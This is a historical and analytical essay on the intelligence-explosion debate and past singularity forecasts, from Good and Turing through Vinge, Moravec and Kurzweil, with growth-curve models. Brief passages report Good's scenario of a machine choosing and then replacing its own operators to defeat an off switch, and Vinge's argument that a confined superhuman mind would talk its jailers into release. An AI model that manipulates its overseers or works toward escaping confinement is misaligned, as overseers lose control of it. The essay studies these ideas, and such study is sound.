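# The debate over an imminent intelligence explosion, and the history of singularity predictions

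## What an intelligence explosion is, and what people disagree about

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which machines design better machines, sharply speeding up progress in machine intelligence. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) and made the argument that people still dispute. For decades, people argued about machines that nobody knew how to build. Today AI systems write most of the code at the companies that develop them, and the leading companies aim to automate the rest of their research.

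Recent definitions of an intelligence explosion focus on speed. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define it as an AI-driven acceleration so strong that advances that would otherwise take years arrive in months or less. Their group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They describe a loop in which AI systems that can do research enlarge the research workforce, because a company can run many copies at once, and the larger workforce then builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. Writers usually call this recursive self-improvement, whether a system alters itself or builds a successor. The end point that people fear or hope for is superintelligence, a machine that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. "Takeoff"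 is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and writers call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes.

Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes feedback loops that run through improvements to software, chip technology and chip production. Software has the shortest delays, since a better method takes effect as soon as someone trains a new model with it, while chip production has the longest because it requires new factories. Most of the current argument is about software alone.

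### Good's argument and where critics attack it

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human at all intellectual activities. His reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. A machine that surpasses humans at every intellectual activity can therefore design better machines than humans can.
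4. Those better machines can do the same in their turn, round after round.

If all four hold, machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers explained why the machine should be able to improve on itself. A machine designed by humans is no better than the best machine humans can design. If it can design a machine better than that, it can also design one better than itself.

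Some critics reject premise 1. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose held that no computer could reproduce human thought, and the philosopher John Searle held that a perfect simulation of a brain might still have no mind. Chalmers avoids Searle's objection by measuring intelligence purely by behavior, because a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. His reply is still relevant because much of the criticism of today's AI is about understanding. Critics who deny that AI understands, but grant that it could behave superintelligently, accept most of what Good's argument requires.

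Premise 2 is true but incomplete, because research also requires experiments, which take computing power, data and time. Chan and colleagues count all of these among the frictions that work against an explosion. Training a leading model can take three months or more, however clever its designers are. They add that a few tasks that are hard to automate could hold up everything else.

Premise 3, which looks like a matter of definition, assumes that there is one thing called intelligence, on which machines can outrank people overall. Many researchers doubt that. Chalmers responds by dropping the word "intelligence". He assumes only that people can build machines that program better than people do, and that better programmers write programs that program better still. Programming ability then explodes by itself, and other abilities rise with it to the extent that they depend on it or correlate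 with it. But an explosion of this sort might be narrow, with machines far ahead of people in mathematics or computer security and not in much else.

Premise 4 is the most disputed. It rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He also shows how the thesis could fail. If a 10 percent gain in intelligence led to a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on, intelligence would never rise more than about 21 percent above its starting point. Chalmers still finds the thesis plausible, because the modest gap between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between inventing the computer and inventing nothing important. But that comparison is between two people facing the same problems, so it doesn't show how much harder the problems become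 once someone has solved the easy ones.

Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. On the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, a computer scientist offered a counterexample. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, then by time T it reaches roughly T log T, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. Machines would keep improving machines without causing an explosion. The computer scientist found it very plausible that machine design has diminishing returns of this kind, as chess does, but did not claim to know. Researchers now often express the question as a single number, the returns to research, or r, which is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles for each doubling of research effort.

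Even if every premise is true, people may decide against an intelligence explosion. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was that humans, or the machines themselves, would be able to build something smarter but choose not to, or would stop others from doing so.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

The speed of an intelligence explosion would depend on the shape of its growth curve. Under exponential growth, a quantity A grows in proportion to its size (dA/dt = kA), so it doubles at fixed intervals. Under hyperbolic growth, the growth rate relative to A also rises as A grows, as when dA/dt = kA^p with p greater than 1. The doubling time then shrinks so quickly that A reaches infinity at a finite date.

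Suppose the first doubling of some measure of AI capability takes 24 months. The table shows the number of months from the start to each level under three assumptions about later doublings.

| Level, relative to the start | Every doubling takes 24 months | Each takes half as long as the last | Each takes 1.2 times as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 4 times | 48 | 36 | 52.8 |
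| 8 times | 72 | 42 | 87.4 |
| 16 times | 96 | 45 | 128.8 |
| 1,024 times | 240 | 47.95 | 623 |

In the halving case, the waits are 24, 12, 6, 3 months and so on, and their running total always stays below 48 months. The hyperbola 48/(48 − t), with t in months, is a smooth curve through these points. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff used the same series in 1985. He reasoned that if AI systems do the work of making computers faster, each doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed of the researchers, which halves the wait for the next doubling. In the right-hand column, growth never stops, but it slows in percentage terms, and a thousandfold gain takes about 52 years instead of four.

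The three cases have the same first row, so it is hard to tell from a short run of data which one describes the world. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows more generally that nobody can tell from the returns over a finite period whether a process will go to infinity.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to get there. Exponential curves in nature usually turn out to be the lower part of an S, and hyperbolic ones should bend too. He emphasizes what he calls the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the loop. In the halving example, the fifth doubling takes six weeks, about half as long as a three-month training run. The pattern therefore has to break around that point, unless developers can improve a model without retraining it or get more than one doubling out of each run. If the gains per run kept growing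 while the runs stayed three months long, progress could still outpace any exponential, but the curve would never become vertical. Ord finds it plausible that growth will start at the pace of human research, speed up as machines take over the work, settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that enthusiasts underestimate how much they are assuming. A quantity that grows 2 percent a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and one that doubles every two years takes twenty. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, by contrast, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousandfold increase at 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. As a caution, Thorstad cites a well-known 1960 model of world population, which grew hyperbolically and reached infinity in 2026. Population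 growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected a total of about 11 billion for 2100. This failure is a good reason to distrust the date at which any such curve reaches infinity, but a weaker reason to dismiss the acceleration before that date. World population did accelerate, rising from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion by 1975.

Another difficulty is deciding what to measure and on what scale. In chess, for example, the standard Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, so the same history of chess programs looks like steady linear progress in Elo and exponential progress in the underlying measure. Ord points out that measures of general AI capability have the same problem. Many models of an intelligence explosion avoid it by tracking computational efficiency, which is easier to define. But an explosion in efficiency is strictly an explosion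 in the amount of AI labor, and how much that would increase intelligence is a separate question.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

Mathematicians call the point where such a curve goes to infinity a singularity. Futurists borrowed the word and use it to mean several other things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted these uses into three schools in a 2007 post on the institute's blog.

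The school of accelerating change, which Yudkowsky associates with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so change keeps getting faster. Its strong form adds that the curves are smooth enough to forecast when particular inventions will arrive. The event horizon school, which goes back to the novelist Vernor Vinge, holds that nobody can foresee what minds smarter than their own would do, so forecasts fail once such minds exist. The intelligence explosion school, which is Good's and Yudkowsky's own, focuses on the loop in which intelligence produces technology that then increases intelligence.

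The mild versions of these claims support one another, but the strong versions conflict. For example, someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, is predicting what superhuman minds will do, which Vinge thought impossible. They are also assuming that the trend would keep the pace it had under human researchers after machines took over the work, which contradicts Good's argument.

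People still use the word "singularity" in different senses. "We are now, like, in the singularity," OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July 2026, describing a gradual passage that was already under way. In Al Jazeera's *Sam Altman says AI has entered 'singularity'*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge disagreed, saying "we aren't there yet." He uses the word to mean AI so capable, and advancing so fast, that it transforms civilization in ways people cannot control or predict, most likely through recursive self-improvement. The two men may disagree more about the word's meaning than about the state of AI. The facts about recursive self-improvement were fairly clear that summer. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that AI was automating parts of research while humans still chose the goals, checked the results and oversaw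 the computing infrastructure.

### What a language model is

The machines at the center of today's argument are mostly language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A language model handles text in short pieces, words or parts of words, and gives every possible next piece a probability. During training, an automatic procedure compares these predictions with real text and adjusts billions of internal numbers to make the actual next piece more probable. To write, the program picks a likely piece, adds it to the text, and repeats. Developers then train the model further on demonstrations by experts. In fields such as mathematics and programming, they also let it make its own attempts, check automatically which ones succeed, and reinforce whatever led to success. Chan and colleagues credit this trial and feedback with much of the recent progress in those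 two fields, but consider it an open question how well the method will work in fields like biology, where feedback is slow, noisy or expensive. When developers also connect a model to tools, so that it can run code, read files and act on the results over many steps, they call it an agent. Such agents now do part of the work of AI research.

### Four positions

Those who think an explosion is near expect AI systems to take over most or all of AI research within a few years. They read the evidence as showing that returns to research are high enough for the feedback loop between AI and AI research to sustain itself. Their most direct opponents agree that AI helps with research but think the loop is too weak for the gains to compound, because ideas get harder to find and progress is limited by experiments, computing power and human tasks that are hard to automate.

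Another group of critics describes language models as "stochastic parrots," a phrase from 2021 for systems that stitch together word forms by probability, without reference to meaning. These critics think that people who talk of superintelligence mistake fluent text for thought. Others see the forecast as an old prophecy whose date is moved each time it passes. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and by 2007 Yudkowsky was complaining that outsiders dismissed the subject as "geek religion."

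These positions answer different questions, so one person can hold several of them, which public argument tends to obscure. Someone can believe that language models understand nothing and still worry about their effect on the pace of research, or accept that people have long predicted an intelligence explosion and still think that AI has now begun to speed up its own development.

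## Predictions of self-improving machines, 1951 to 1985

Alan Turing, who developed the theory of the general-purpose computer in the 1930s, was among the first scientists to tell the public that machines would overtake people. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a 1951 talk on the BBC radio program *The '51 Society*, he proposed starting with a fairly simple machine and educating it. A schoolmaster who knew nothing of its inner workings would teach it with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. The machine would keep indexes of its past choices and their results, and at a late stage it would probably study its own rules for choosing and find better ones. Once machine thinking had started, Turing said, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers." He argued that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, because machines would not die and could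 sharpen their wits by conversing with one another.

Turing relied on learning and barely hinted at machines that improve their own design. He expected great opposition, some of it from intellectuals afraid for their jobs. He thought they were probably mistaken, since they would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines. He gave no date in this talk, but in another BBC broadcast that May, *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), he said the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

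In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann described a critical level of complexity for machines that build other machines. A machine below that level can only produce simpler ones, but a machine above it can produce others "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself," and the process can become explosive. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, quotes the lectures.

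People now cite von Neumann more often for a remark he never published. His friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled it in a memorial article in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* in 1958, the year after von Neumann died. They had discussed the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human life as people knew it could not continue. Ulam's report is secondhand, one sentence long, and doesn't mention thinking machines. But the metaphor is strong, because a mathematical function takes almost every possible value near an essential singularity and so behaves far more wildly than a hyperbola climbing to infinity.

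### The perceptron and Simon's forecasts

Newspapers introduced readers to the idea of self-reproducing thinking machines in July 1958, after the US Navy showed reporters the perceptron. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had designed it as a network of artificial neurons that adjusts its connections when it makes a mistake. The New York Times carried a wire report that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence," though the demonstration showed only a simulation on a Weather Bureau computer learning to tell left from right after fifty tries. Rosenblatt later compared the press to "a pack of happy bloodhounds," but the expectations came from the Navy, and he had told reporters himself that such machines could in principle reproduce on an assembly line.

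Herbert Simon, later a Nobel laureate in economics, and Allen Newell had helped write a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a standard work on logic. In a talk in November 1957, which he and Newell published the next year, Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics valued. He also predicted that by then most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

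Simon did not forecast an intelligence explosion. He extrapolated from programs that already worked, and he expected people to keep their jobs because machines would not have the same advantage over them in every task. His chess forecast missed its deadline by thirty years, as no computer beat a reigning world champion in a match until 1997. Hubert Dreyfus used Simon's forecasts to criticize the whole field in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation. He argued that researchers had mistaken early success on simple problems for the first step toward general intelligence. He was right that progress would be slow, but the missed deadline did not prove his larger claim that computers could never reach general intelligence. The computer that won in 1997 didn't settle the question either, because it could do little besides play chess.

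### Good's explosion and its price

I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, used the word "explosion" in a 1959 lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, six years before the paper that made it famous. He said that once a machine was good enough, people could use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would clearly follow. Muehlhauser quotes the rest of the passage, in which Good expected machines to take over all the problems of science and technology, so that nobody would need to work. Good thought the outcome could be utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

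In his 1965 paper, Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century. He offered no calculation for this and said that his conclusions were mainly opinions, as they had to be on such a subject. Most of the paper is about how a very large network of artificial neurons might store memories and meanings. An economist had valued the life's work of John Maynard Keynes at 100 billion pounds or more, and Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain," meaning that the machine might do harm on that scale instead.

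Later accounts tend to leave out that doubt. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* ends his best-known sentence at "the last invention that man need ever make," omitting his condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. In 1970 Good explained why an off switch might not be enough. The machine could recommend its own operators, choosing older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. Good wanted an association to study the problem and hoped people would thoroughly discuss the safeguards by 1980. The most visible interest came from the film director Stanley Kubrick, who consulted him for *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

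### *Life* magazine and the Lighthill report

*Life* magazine brought the idea to a mass audience in November 1970. The journalist Brad Darrach wrote about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute that could plan a route around simple obstacles. He quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, as saying that a machine would have human-level general intelligence in three to eight years. It would then "educate itself with fantastic speed" and reach genius level within months, and a few months later its powers would be incalculable. Minsky said afterward that Darrach had misquoted him, so the article is better evidence of what a popular magazine could print as expert opinion than of what Minsky believed. Darrach also consulted other researchers, many of whom thought the schedule was wishful. A common reply was "give us 15 years," or until 1985.

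A report published by Britain's Science Research Council in 1973 was much less optimistic. The council, which paid for much of the country's AI research, had asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to assess the field as an outsider. Lighthill found value in industrial automation and in using computers to study the brain, but little in the work meant to connect the two, especially the attempt to build general-purpose robots. He wrote that no part of AI had "produced the major impact that was then promised." Scientists he respected had told him in letters that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by 2000, which he took as another reason to be skeptical.

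Lighthill's technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion." When a program searches for a solution, each extra move or fact multiplies the number of possibilities it has to check. If each step offers ten options, a ten-step plan has ten billion versions. A method that works in a toy world can therefore be useless in the real world, however fast the computer gets. This directly challenges the assumption that better machines will keep producing better machines, because difficulty may grow faster than ability.

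John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence," replied that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start and that much of their work aimed to avoid it. He and Donald Michie of Edinburgh debated Lighthill on television in 1973. The council nevertheless cut its support, and only a few British universities kept substantial AI groups. Lighthill described the programs of his day fairly well, but the combinatorial explosion limits blind search, and he had no proof that a machine could not learn which possibilities were worth trying.

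### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) made the most precise forecast of the period in *Doomsday*, a paper in *Science*. They calculated that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois and a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. The paper belongs in this history because its feedback loop has the same form as the one people now expect from AI.

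In most species, crowding slows growth, because animals compete for food and attract predators. Von Foerster and colleagues proposed that humans are different because they communicate. A larger population can cooperate more effectively against nature, so the growth rate per person rises with the number of people. They wrote this rate as a₀N^(1/k), where N is the population and a₀ and k are constants to be found from the data. The population then grows as

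dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k).

When k is close to 1, this is nearly proportional to N², so a population twice as large adds about four times as many people a year. The authors fitted the solution to 24 estimates of world population covering almost two thousand years and got

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the year. The typical deviation from the estimates was about 7 percent. On this curve each doubling takes about half the time that remains before the final date. (The printed paper has a factor of 0.445 in place of a half, apparently a slip, since its own general formula gives 0.50.)

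The fitted date had an error margin of 5.5 years either way, giving a range from 2021 to 2032. Even without that margin, a date rounded to a hundredth of a year covers nearly four days, so it cannot pick out a single one. One of those days was von Foerster's birthday. "It was a joke," the population scientist Joel Cohen said in Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026), an article in *Newsweek*. Von Foerster and his co-authors made other jokes. They assured people worried about famine that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve, because "They will be squeezed to death." They also ran the formula backward and found that the first human had lived about 200 billion years ago, far longer than astronomers' estimates of the age of the universe.

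Some reporters presented the prediction without qualification, as in Science News' *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960). TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* explained that von Foerster did not believe it and wanted to draw attention to population control. The cartoonist Walt Kelly used the prediction in his comic strip *Pogo*. The historian Alan MacEachern, who went through von Foerster's papers for *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026), found that von Foerster had trained as a magician and kept pretending to be serious when critics wrote to *Science*. Von Foerster once prepared a withering reply to a letter, learned at the last minute that the letter was a joke, and had to rewrite his reply. His serious proposal was a "peoplo-stat," a means of holding the population steady, which in 1960 meant cutting the birth rate roughly in half.

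The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates at the middle of each year.

| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |

For more than thirty years, world population was higher than the formula predicted. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 note in *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule." Accounts differ on when the formula began to fail. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) says the divergence became evident from the late 1970s, while MacEachern, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), puts it at about 1993. Most of the gap comes from measuring different things. The actual growth rate, then under 2 percent a year, fell below the formula's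 rate in the 1970s. But the population was still about a tenth larger than predicted, and it stayed above the prediction until about 1993. Judged by total population alone, the forecast therefore seemed on track for well over a decade after the mechanism behind it had stopped working.

Half of that mechanism continued to work. People kept improving technology, and the food supply broadly kept up, as von Foerster and his colleagues had assumed. But better living conditions stopped producing larger families. Cohen pointed out to *Newsweek* that von Foerster had not allowed for couples wanting fewer children. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, roughly the cut that von Foerster and his colleagues had asked for.

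A close fit to a long history did not indicate this in advance. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) finds that the inverse of world population, 1/N, fell along a nearly straight line from about 1700 to 2000, as it does in hyperbolic growth. The line reaches zero in 2030, a few years after the date in the 1960 paper, although the data run about four decades further. According to *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012), the same method applied to world economic output up to 1973 gives a different date, with output becoming infinite on 23 July 2005.

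When the date arrived in 2026, journalists mostly made light of the failed prediction. *Newsweek* ran a headline saying that the scientists "got it all wrong," and Reich (2026), in *Heute sollte die Welt untergehen* ("The world was supposed to end today"), explained to Swiss readers why the world had not ended. Several writers noted that many governments now worry about too few births. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, linked the renewed talk of doomsday to "hyperbolic anxieties" about AI. The complexity scientist Luis Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, objected to treating it as a failed prophecy. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026), he argued that the paper's lesson was that past data cannot reliably predict the future of systems that adapt and regulate themselves. That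 lesson counts equally against assuming that the slow progress of the past will continue and against putting a date on an explosion.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

Scott Alexander's *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019) connected the failed population forecast to AI. He argued that more people had produced more technology, which had supported more people, until growth in wealth stopped leading to growth in population. He suggested that AI could restart this cycle by turning money directly into researchers.

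Ray Solomonoff had built a model on that idea in 1985. He was one of the small group who attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI research got its name, and he published the model in the journal *Human Systems Management*. It begins once machines can do the work of computer scientists. Let C be the effective size of the research community, counting machines by the number of people they match, and x the amount of such research capacity that a dollar buys. With R dollars spent on machines each year and a constant A for the productivity of research,

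dC/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = AC.

The first equation adds each year's purchases to the community. In the second, the percentage improvement in value for money is proportional to the community's size. Together they give dC/dt = AC²/2 plus a constant, which is essentially von Foerster's curve with researchers in place of people. Even if spending never rises, C reaches infinity at a finite date, which Solomonoff called the "infinity point."

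The model assumes that A stays constant, so that a researcher adds the same percentage improvement however many improvements others have already found. If progress instead gets harder, and A shrinks in proportion to x^(−β), the model still reaches infinity when β is less than 1, but growth is only exponential when β equals 1 and slower than exponential when β is greater than 1. In today's terms β is 1/r, where r is the returns to research, so the model reaches infinity only if r is greater than 1. Nobody could measure r for this kind of loop in 1985, because no machine could do a computer scientist's work.

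## How the singularity got its name, its dates and its critics, 1983 to 2015

Two years before Solomonoff published his equations, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea the name it still has. He first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982 and first used the word in print in January 1983, in a short opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*. The passage appears under *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the center of a black hole. He thought science-fiction writers had already run into this problem, because a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress enough for readers to understand its world.

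Ten years later, Vinge (1993) developed the remark into an argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterward. He saw four ways this could happen. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users. People might become so closely linked to computers that the combination counted as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

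The first three depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his date on the steady improvement of computers over the previous few decades. He acknowledged the writer Charles Platt's point that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so he gave specific dates. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended.

Vinge expected a sudden change by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, because the only way to test a new design is to let it live or die. Humans can run the test in their heads, which is thousands of times faster. Minds that run such tests faster still would leave humans as far behind as humans have left other animals. Good had made much the same argument, but Vinge thought Good had avoided its most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would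 not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Vinge doubted that anyone could prevent the singularity or confine a superhuman machine. He argued that automation gives such an advantage in business and war that a country banning it would only ensure that someone else developed it first. To show why confinement would fail, he asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly than the prisoner. Over the years, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release. Vinge called a mind that is merely fast "weakly" superhuman. He expected the stronger kind to differ in quality too, since a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years would probably still have no human insights.

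Vinge was less sure that the singularity would happen than his abstract suggests. At a workshop in 1992, most participants estimated that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, but a minority thought single neurons might compute so much that computers were ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. If the minority was right, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complicated chips. The speed of individual processors did stall in about 2005, but mainly because of heat, and manufacturers kept adding computing power by putting more processors side by side.

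### Moravec's estimates of the brain

To predict when computers would match the brain, someone had to estimate how much computing a brain does. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, worked on that estimate for three decades. As a student in the early 1970s, he worked on computer vision and found that his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow even for that. His adviser, John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that researchers still needed theoretical breakthroughs.

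Moravec's best-known method estimates the brain's computing power from the retina, the part of the nervous system whose function is easiest to compare with a program. According to his draft chapter, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, the retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes 100 trillion instructions a second.

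Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, listed his successive estimates with unusual candor:

| Time of estimate | Operations per second needed | Machine he had in mind | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, built by a project on the scale of Apollo | About ten years later |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer, with the effort that goes into weapons research | About 20 years later |
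| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

The early dates slipped mainly because nobody paid for the machines. Once Moravec assumed only that ordinary computers would keep getting cheaper, his date hardly moved, even though his estimate of the brain's power rose tenfold. The hardware forecast turned out well. In January 2025 Nvidia began selling a $2,000 graphics card (about $1,000 in 1998 dollars) that does about 100 trillion operations a second.

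Moravec (1998) argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that AI programs tend to improve as fast as researchers get faster hardware. If so, McCarthy's missing breakthroughs would matter less than faster hardware. But scaling up from the retina assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimeter as a thin layer of cells that detects edges, and Moravec had no way to check this.

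### Kurzweil's law and his two dates

Ray Kurzweil made the singularity famous. He had invented a reading machine for the blind and worked on speech recognition, and he took up forecasting because he had noticed that most inventions fail through bad timing. He introduced what he calls the law of accelerating returns in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, explained it at length. The reasoning runs as follows:

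1. People use the best methods from one stage of technology to create the next stage, so progress feeds on itself and grows exponentially.
2. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on developing it, so the growth rate itself rises.
3. Any particular method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually reaches its limits, and its progress follows an S-shaped curve.
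4. When that happens, innovators switch to a new method, so the technology as a whole keeps growing exponentially.

Kurzweil's main evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, showing how much computing speed $1,000 would buy. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, then every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to take over.

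He also gave a simple model. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N the amount spent on computing. Then, with constants C₁ and C₂,

V = C₁W and dW/dt = C₂NV.

If spending is constant, knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially. Kurzweil assumed that spending grows exponentially too, in which case the growth rate also rises exponentially. He fitted a curve of this kind to his data:

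calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

This curve rises faster than any ordinary exponential but, unlike Solomonoff's, never reaches infinity, because spending grows independently of what the machines can do. On the fitted curve, computing power per dollar doubles about every 14 months in 2000 and about every 8 months in 2045, but nothing special happens to the curve that year. Kurzweil himself said that growth would stay finite and would only look vertical to people with unenhanced intelligence. He also wrote that technology was approaching the "knee of the curve," where growth becomes explosive, but an exponential curve has no knee, and where it seems to bend depends on the chart's scale.

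Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the Singularity comes from a threshold he chose. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the calculation from his 2005 book. He estimated that a human brain does about 10¹⁶ calculations a second, so ten billion people do 10²⁶. He expected that in the early 2030s $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁷ calculations a second and the world would spend at least a trillion dollars a year on computing. Each year's new machines would then match the raw computing power of the whole human race, but Kurzweil did not consider that profound enough to be the Singularity. He placed it in the mid-2040s, when he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations a second and a year's production to have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. AI Impacts could find no reason why the Singularity should come at that point rather than when machines first match human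 capacity.

The date of 2029 is for human-level intelligence. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) expected computers to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, by the end of the 2020s. The machines would need software as well as hardware, and he expected the software to come mostly from copying the brain. He wrote that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year and that researchers had already modeled a couple dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, so they would understand all of them within two decades. AI Impacts objects that he never measured the progress of this work in years, so nothing shows that the software would be ready when the hardware was. Language models owe little to brain scans. They are closer to a suggestion Kurzweil made in passing in 2001, that computers would learn to read in the 2010s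 and that people could then have them read all the world's literature.

He was not very worried that the estimate of the brain's computing power might be wrong. His 2001 figure was 200 times Moravec's, but if computing power per dollar doubles every year, a factor of 200 shifts the date by less than eight years. If that growth slowed, the same error would shift the date by more.

Good expected self-improving machines to break with everything before them, whereas Kurzweil expected them to continue an old trend. Kurzweil predicted that machines would gain access to their own source code and redesign themselves faster and faster, which was his answer to the objection that progress must slow down once it becomes too fast for human minds to follow. He also expected people to merge with the machines instead of being left behind, as Good had imagined. Kurzweil has kept to his dates. In 2017 he called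 2029 "the consistent date I've predicted," as Galeon and Reedy (2017) reported in *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*. The publisher's description of a later book by Kurzweil also keeps 2045, though the predicted increase in human intelligence is now a millionfold instead of a billionfold. The accuracy of his many other forecasts is disputed.

### Joy's alarm and Lanier's doubts

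Bill Joy, a cofounder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was one of the first prominent people to become alarmed. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long essay in *Wired*, Joy (2000) described meeting Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998. Kurzweil was arguing with the philosopher John Searle, who said people could not become robots because robots could not be conscious. Joy had always thought of intelligent robots as science fiction, and he was shaken to hear someone he respected describe them as a near-term possibility.

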